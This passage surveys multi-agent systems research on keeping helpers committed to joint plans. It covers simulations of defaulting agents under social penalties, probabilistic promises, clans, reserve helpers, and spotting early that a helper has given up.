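The first experiments, in *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999), simulated a team of 12 agents with 400 tasks a week for a year. Each task was worth between 5 and 100. A scheduler assigned the tasks at the start of the week, and agents then received a total of 250 to 350 outside offers, each worth between 100 and 195. To accept an offer, an agent had to default on a team task, which another agent took over if one was free. Each default also caused a loss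 that the team shared equally, so the agent that defaulted bore only a twelfth of it.

Without a social penalty, agents defaulted on more than 90% of these occasions. Defaulting made sense for each agent individually. The shared cost of a default was at least 109, but the defaulter's share could be as low as about 9, much less than it stood to gain from the outside job. However, every other agent also paid about 9, and they defaulted in turn. After these costs, the team's income from tasks was about −2.7 times what it would have been if nobody had defaulted. Even with the income from outside jobs, the average agent made a loss.

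Sullivan and colleagues then gave each agent a score that fell when it defaulted, and fell five times as much if nobody could replace it. The scheduler gave the most valuable tasks to the agents with the best scores. When the scheduler assigned at least ten tasks per agent this way, agents defaulted far less often and earned slightly more than they would have by doing all their original tasks.

Agents became more likely to default as the number of team tasks rose, until every agent was busy all the time. The researchers had expected fewer defaults, because replacements would be harder to find. But the scheduler still used scores to assign only the 120 best tasks. With more tasks to choose from, those 120 were closer in value, so the same rule penalized agents less for a bad score.

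Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, compared two penalties in teams of 60 agents. Under the ranking policy, agents with better scores again received more valuable tasks. Under the discount policy, the scheduler assigned tasks at random but cut each agent's pay for ten tasks a week, based on the agent's own record and, to a lesser extent, the team's. Under both policies, the weight of a default halved every week.

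An agent deciding whether to default compared its immediate gain with the income it expected to lose in later weeks. Some agents also considered "brownie points", a private measure of how responsible they had been. An agent gained points by keeping a commitment, especially when it did a low-value task instead of accepting a valuable offer. The points gave these agents a reason to keep their commitments regardless of how others would react.

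Grosz and colleagues varied how busy the team was and how many outside offers it received. In their main setting, the team received 30 outside offers for every 100 tasks, and five-sixths of the agents had a team task at any given time.

| Change | Share of offers that led to defaults | Average agent's total income | Team's income from tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busier team, either policy | Fell | Fell | Rose, then fell when every agent was busy |
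| More outside offers, ranking policy | Fell | Rose up to 30 offers per 100 tasks, then fell | Fell |
| More outside offers, discount policy | Fell | Rose slightly | Fell |

Much of this depended on whether replacements were available. Under the ranking policy, 5% of offers had no replacement in the main setting, but this rose to 48% when there were 75 offers per 100 tasks. Under the discount policy, the figure stayed below 6% because agents defaulted less often and used up fewer replacements. Agents could also predict their losses better under the discount policy, since their pay didn't depend on how others ranked. They tended to earn more as a team and slightly less individually, partly because the simulation discarded the pay it deducted.

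Agents did best when they sometimes defaulted. Under the ranking policy, average income was highest when agents gave brownie points a 10% weight and counted later losses at two-thirds of the loss they expected in the next week. Under the discount policy, they did best when they gave brownie points no weight and counted later losses at 5.7 times the next week's. A team that never let anyone leave would have missed valuable outside work. This agrees with Sandholm and Lesser's case for letting agents pay to leave contracts.

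Both policies left room for free-riding. When Grosz and colleagues mixed more and less responsible agents, the less responsible ones earned slightly more, because they kept all the income from outside jobs while everyone shared the cost of their defaults. A team of only less responsible agents earned less per agent than a team of responsible ones. Grosz and colleagues conclude that the gain is too small to give designers much incentive to build irresponsible agents. That is reasonable for designers who care about the team's results, but a designer who cares only about their own agent would still take a small gain. Making the defaulter pay the whole cost would remove the advantage, but Grosz and colleagues expect that it would also stop nearly all defaulting and so reduce individual incomes.

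The discount policy also has little effect on an agent whose reputation is already bad, because that agent has already lost nearly all the pay the policy can take away. Each default with a replacement adds 1 to the agent's bad-record score. Under the policy's formula, going from 5 to 6 cuts the individual part of the pay factor from 0.52 to 0.35, while going from 9 to 10 cuts it only from 0.07 to 0.04. In the pilot experiments, agents similarly had less to lose as the end of the simulated year approached.

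SPIRE's social penalties discourage agents from defaulting when a better opportunity comes up, which is one way a sincere helper's motivation can change. The penalties should also deter an agent that lies about its willingness to help, if it expects to keep working with the team. The experiments didn't test whether they deter lying, because the agents defaulted only in response to offers they received after the scheduler had assigned their tasks. The experiments also didn't vary how long a commitment had to last.

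Heavy penalties can also discourage agents from committing at all. Grosz and colleagues describe experiments by Teague and Sonenberg, who compared fixed penalties for leaving with a version of brownie points. Both reduced defaults, but the penalties generally produced worse results for the group, because agents refused to join collaborative tasks when they expected a better offer later.

### Promises that state a probability

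Durfee and Singh criticize leveled commitment contracts because the initiator knows what penalty it will receive if the helper leaves, but not how likely the helper is to leave. The initiator can't see the helper's other opportunities or how the helper's goals might change, so a penalty of 5 may come with a 2% or a 60% chance of failure. Durfee and Singh would have the helper promise a probability of success instead.

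In their earlier example of the robot and the gate, the promise allowed for a switch that sometimes failed. A promise can also allow for the robot deciding that the job is no longer worth doing. In a second version, the switch always works, but there is a 50% chance that a crowd will make the robot's trip unpleasant. The robot learns whether there is a crowd after its first step. If it goes on to open the gate, its total reward is about 1 without a crowd and −5 with one. If it turns away from the crowd, it gets −0.8 instead. An open gate is worth 3 to the human.

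If the robot promises to open the gate whatever happens, its average reward is −2 and the combined value is 1. If it promises a 50% chance and opens the gate only when there is no crowd, its average reward is about 0.1. The combined value is about 1.6, assuming a 50% chance of an open gate is worth half as much to the human as a certain one. If the robot makes no promise and stays away, the combined value is −0.8. The weaker promise is best because it lets the robot skip the trip when there is a crowd, which is when the trip is worst.

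This promise guarantees that the robot will follow a policy that had at least a 50% chance of opening the gate when it made the promise. On a day without a crowd, the robot can't turn away just because a new job looks slightly better, which a promise to help "unless something better comes up" would have allowed. The gate may still stay shut, and the human gets no compensation if it does.

The robot may also do better by promising less than it could achieve. In the version with an unreliable switch and time for two tries, Durfee and Singh tested a simplified planning method that doesn't foresee every possible change in rewards. A robot using this method did best by promising about a 75% chance, while robots using the other two methods did best at about 90%. The lower promise gave the robot more policies to choose from when it learned something new.

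A probabilistic promise allows for changes in the helper's motivation by including them in the forecast. This depends on the helper having a good model of what it might come to want and what its actions will do. If the robot discovers that the switch works less often than it believed, its original policy may no longer give the human a reasonable chance of an open gate, and it may have no policy left that would achieve the promised probability. Durfee and Singh regard this as an open problem.

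Stating a probability doesn't prevent dishonesty, because a helper can say 95% whatever its true chance of delivering. A payment that depends on the stated probability could help. For example, a helper that states a probability $p$ could pay the initiator $100(1-p)^2$ if it delivers and $100p^2$ if it doesn't. A helper with a 60% chance of delivering then pays 24 on average if it says 60%, and 33 if it says 90%. Its expected payment is lowest when it states its true chance, so the initiator gets a forecast as well as some compensation. But this is still a penalty, and like other penalties it is weak against a helper that has nothing to pay with.

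### Clans

Another approach gives the helper a lasting reason to help. Griffiths and Luck have agents form clans, groups of agents that trust each other and have similar objectives. A clan lasts for many tasks, unlike a team that forms around a single plan. But an agent should leave the clan when it no longer benefits from membership.

An agent tries to form a clan when it is missing chances to cooperate, has too many agents to search through, lacks information about others, or sees too much joint work fail when agents carry it out. It approaches the agents it trusts most and tells them which goals it pursues most often. This reveals private information, but it lets the others judge whether membership would be useful to them.

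Each agent also has a kinship motivation, which it satisfies by helping members of its clan. In the earlier illustration, when agent 4 lost interest in the large box, storing it was worth only 0.5 and the burden of lifting was 1. If helping a member of its clan is worth another 1, the total is 1.5, and agent 4 keeps its promise. Kinship depends on how much an agent needs cooperation and how much it knows about others, so it should change more slowly than agent 4's tidiness, which changes when the agent sees boxes. But another motivation can still outweigh kinship. If agent 4's power runs low and recharging is worth 6, the agent will go to the charging point instead.

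Griffiths and Luck tested clans in a simulation with randomly generated abilities, goals, plans, motivations and reliability. They compared agents without clans with agents whose kinship motivation was low, medium or high.

When agents had clans, fewer joint activities failed at execution time, and the improvement grew with the strength of kinship. Agents with clans completed significantly more joint activities than agents without them when kinship was high, but fewer when it was low. Griffiths and Luck attribute the shortfall at low kinship to the time agents spent reasoning about clans, which left less time to act. When kinship was high, agents accepted more requests and broke fewer commitments, which more than made up for the lost time.

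A count of failures can mislead, since the low-kinship agents had fewer failures only because they attempted less together. The high-kinship result is better evidence that a clan makes commitments hold, because failures fell while successes rose. It still doesn't show how much of the improvement came from kept promises rather than from agents accepting more requests.

Clans directly counter shifting motivation, but they offer little to an initiator that distrusts every agent it could ask, because agents invite those they already trust. An agent should also leave its clan if it comes to distrust the other members. A dishonest agent with a good record could still join and benefit from the others' help. The simulation was closed to newcomers, so it didn't test how well clans cope with agents that arrive, exploit others and leave.

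### Asking more helpers than the plan needs

When an initiator can't make any one agent more dependable, it can ask several to do the same action. Griffiths and colleagues call this redundant annotation, because the initiator marks one action in its plan with several agents. It then chooses the most trusted agent, or combination of agents, from those that accept.

Asking several helpers protects the initiator against refusals. If each of three helpers independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. But once the initiator has chosen one helper and released the others, it is as exposed to reneging as if it had asked only one.

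To guard against reneging, a planner has to keep reserve helpers available until execution time. A helper with a trust value of 0.6 and a lapse rate of 0.02 a day has a 49% chance of delivering after ten days. The chance that at least one delivers is 74% with two such helpers and 87% with three. These figures assume the helpers fail independently. If a rush of deliveries would draw all three away at once, the reserves raise the chance of delivery much less.

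The initiator may be able to limit extra messaging by sending one broadcast, but agents it books as reserves and doesn't use will still lose trust in it. Suppose an agent starts with 0.55 trust in the initiator, needs at least 0.5 to help, and cuts its trust by 10% after each unused booking. After one such booking, its trust is 0.495, and it refuses the next request. An initiator that always books reserves may run out of agents willing to work with it.

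Griffiths and colleagues therefore recommend asking several helpers only when the value of the goal is above a high threshold. They point out that keeping a helper in reserve wastes time that another agent could have used. This waste matters to someone designing the whole system, but it matters to someone designing a single competitive agent only when other agents begin to refuse to help.

A leveled commitment contract, which lets an agent back out by paying a penalty, could reduce the resentment. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that an agent can make offers to several others at once and back out of all but one. Each agent it released would receive a penalty payment, so a reserve would receive something for staying available.

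Some assignments also offer less protection than they appear to. The initiator can ask the same two agents about both parts of a two-part joint action and let them choose. But those two agents can't carry out three simultaneous parts, because each can do only one thing at a time.

Keeping reserves reduces the chance that one helper's failure will ruin the plan, and it does this equally well whether the helper lied, forgot or changed its mind. It does not affect the helper's motivation or honesty.

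### Noticing early that a helper has given up

A reserve is most useful if the initiator finds out in time that it needs one. Helpers that follow the duty to inform partners will tell the initiator when they withdraw. To check on helpers that might not report their withdrawal, the initiator can compare their actions with what they would do if they still intended to help.

Suppose agent 4 promised to be at the large box at noon, and agent 1 thinks there is an 82% chance that agent 4 is still willing to go. Suppose also that a willing agent takes 90% of its steps towards the box, while an unwilling one wanders and takes only half its steps in that direction. If agent 1 sees agent 4 take one step away from the box, the chance that agent 4 is willing falls to 48%. After two such steps in a row it is 15%, and after three it is 4%.

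The conclusion depends on knowing what a willing helper would do. Agent 4 may have moved three steps away from the box to recharge so it has enough power for the lift, which would be a good sign. Agent 1 could ask before replacing it. A wrong accusation would waste a good helper, and booking a second one might lower that agent's trust as well.

Some failures come without warning. A liar can walk towards the box for as long as that takes little effort. Until the day itself, the helper with quasi-hyperbolic discounting in an earlier example preferred to keep its promise, so its actions would have looked right until it was too late. Monitoring therefore works best when the job requires long, visible preparation that is too much trouble for a helper that doesn't mean to finish.

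Monitoring alone reduces only the loss from failure, and only if agent 1 acts while a replacement can still arrive in time. Suppose agent 4 is ten minutes' walk from the box and agent 2 is fifteen. Agent 4 can wander all morning and still arrive by noon if it leaves by 11:50, but agent 1 must send for agent 2 by 11:45, before it can be sure that agent 4 will be late.
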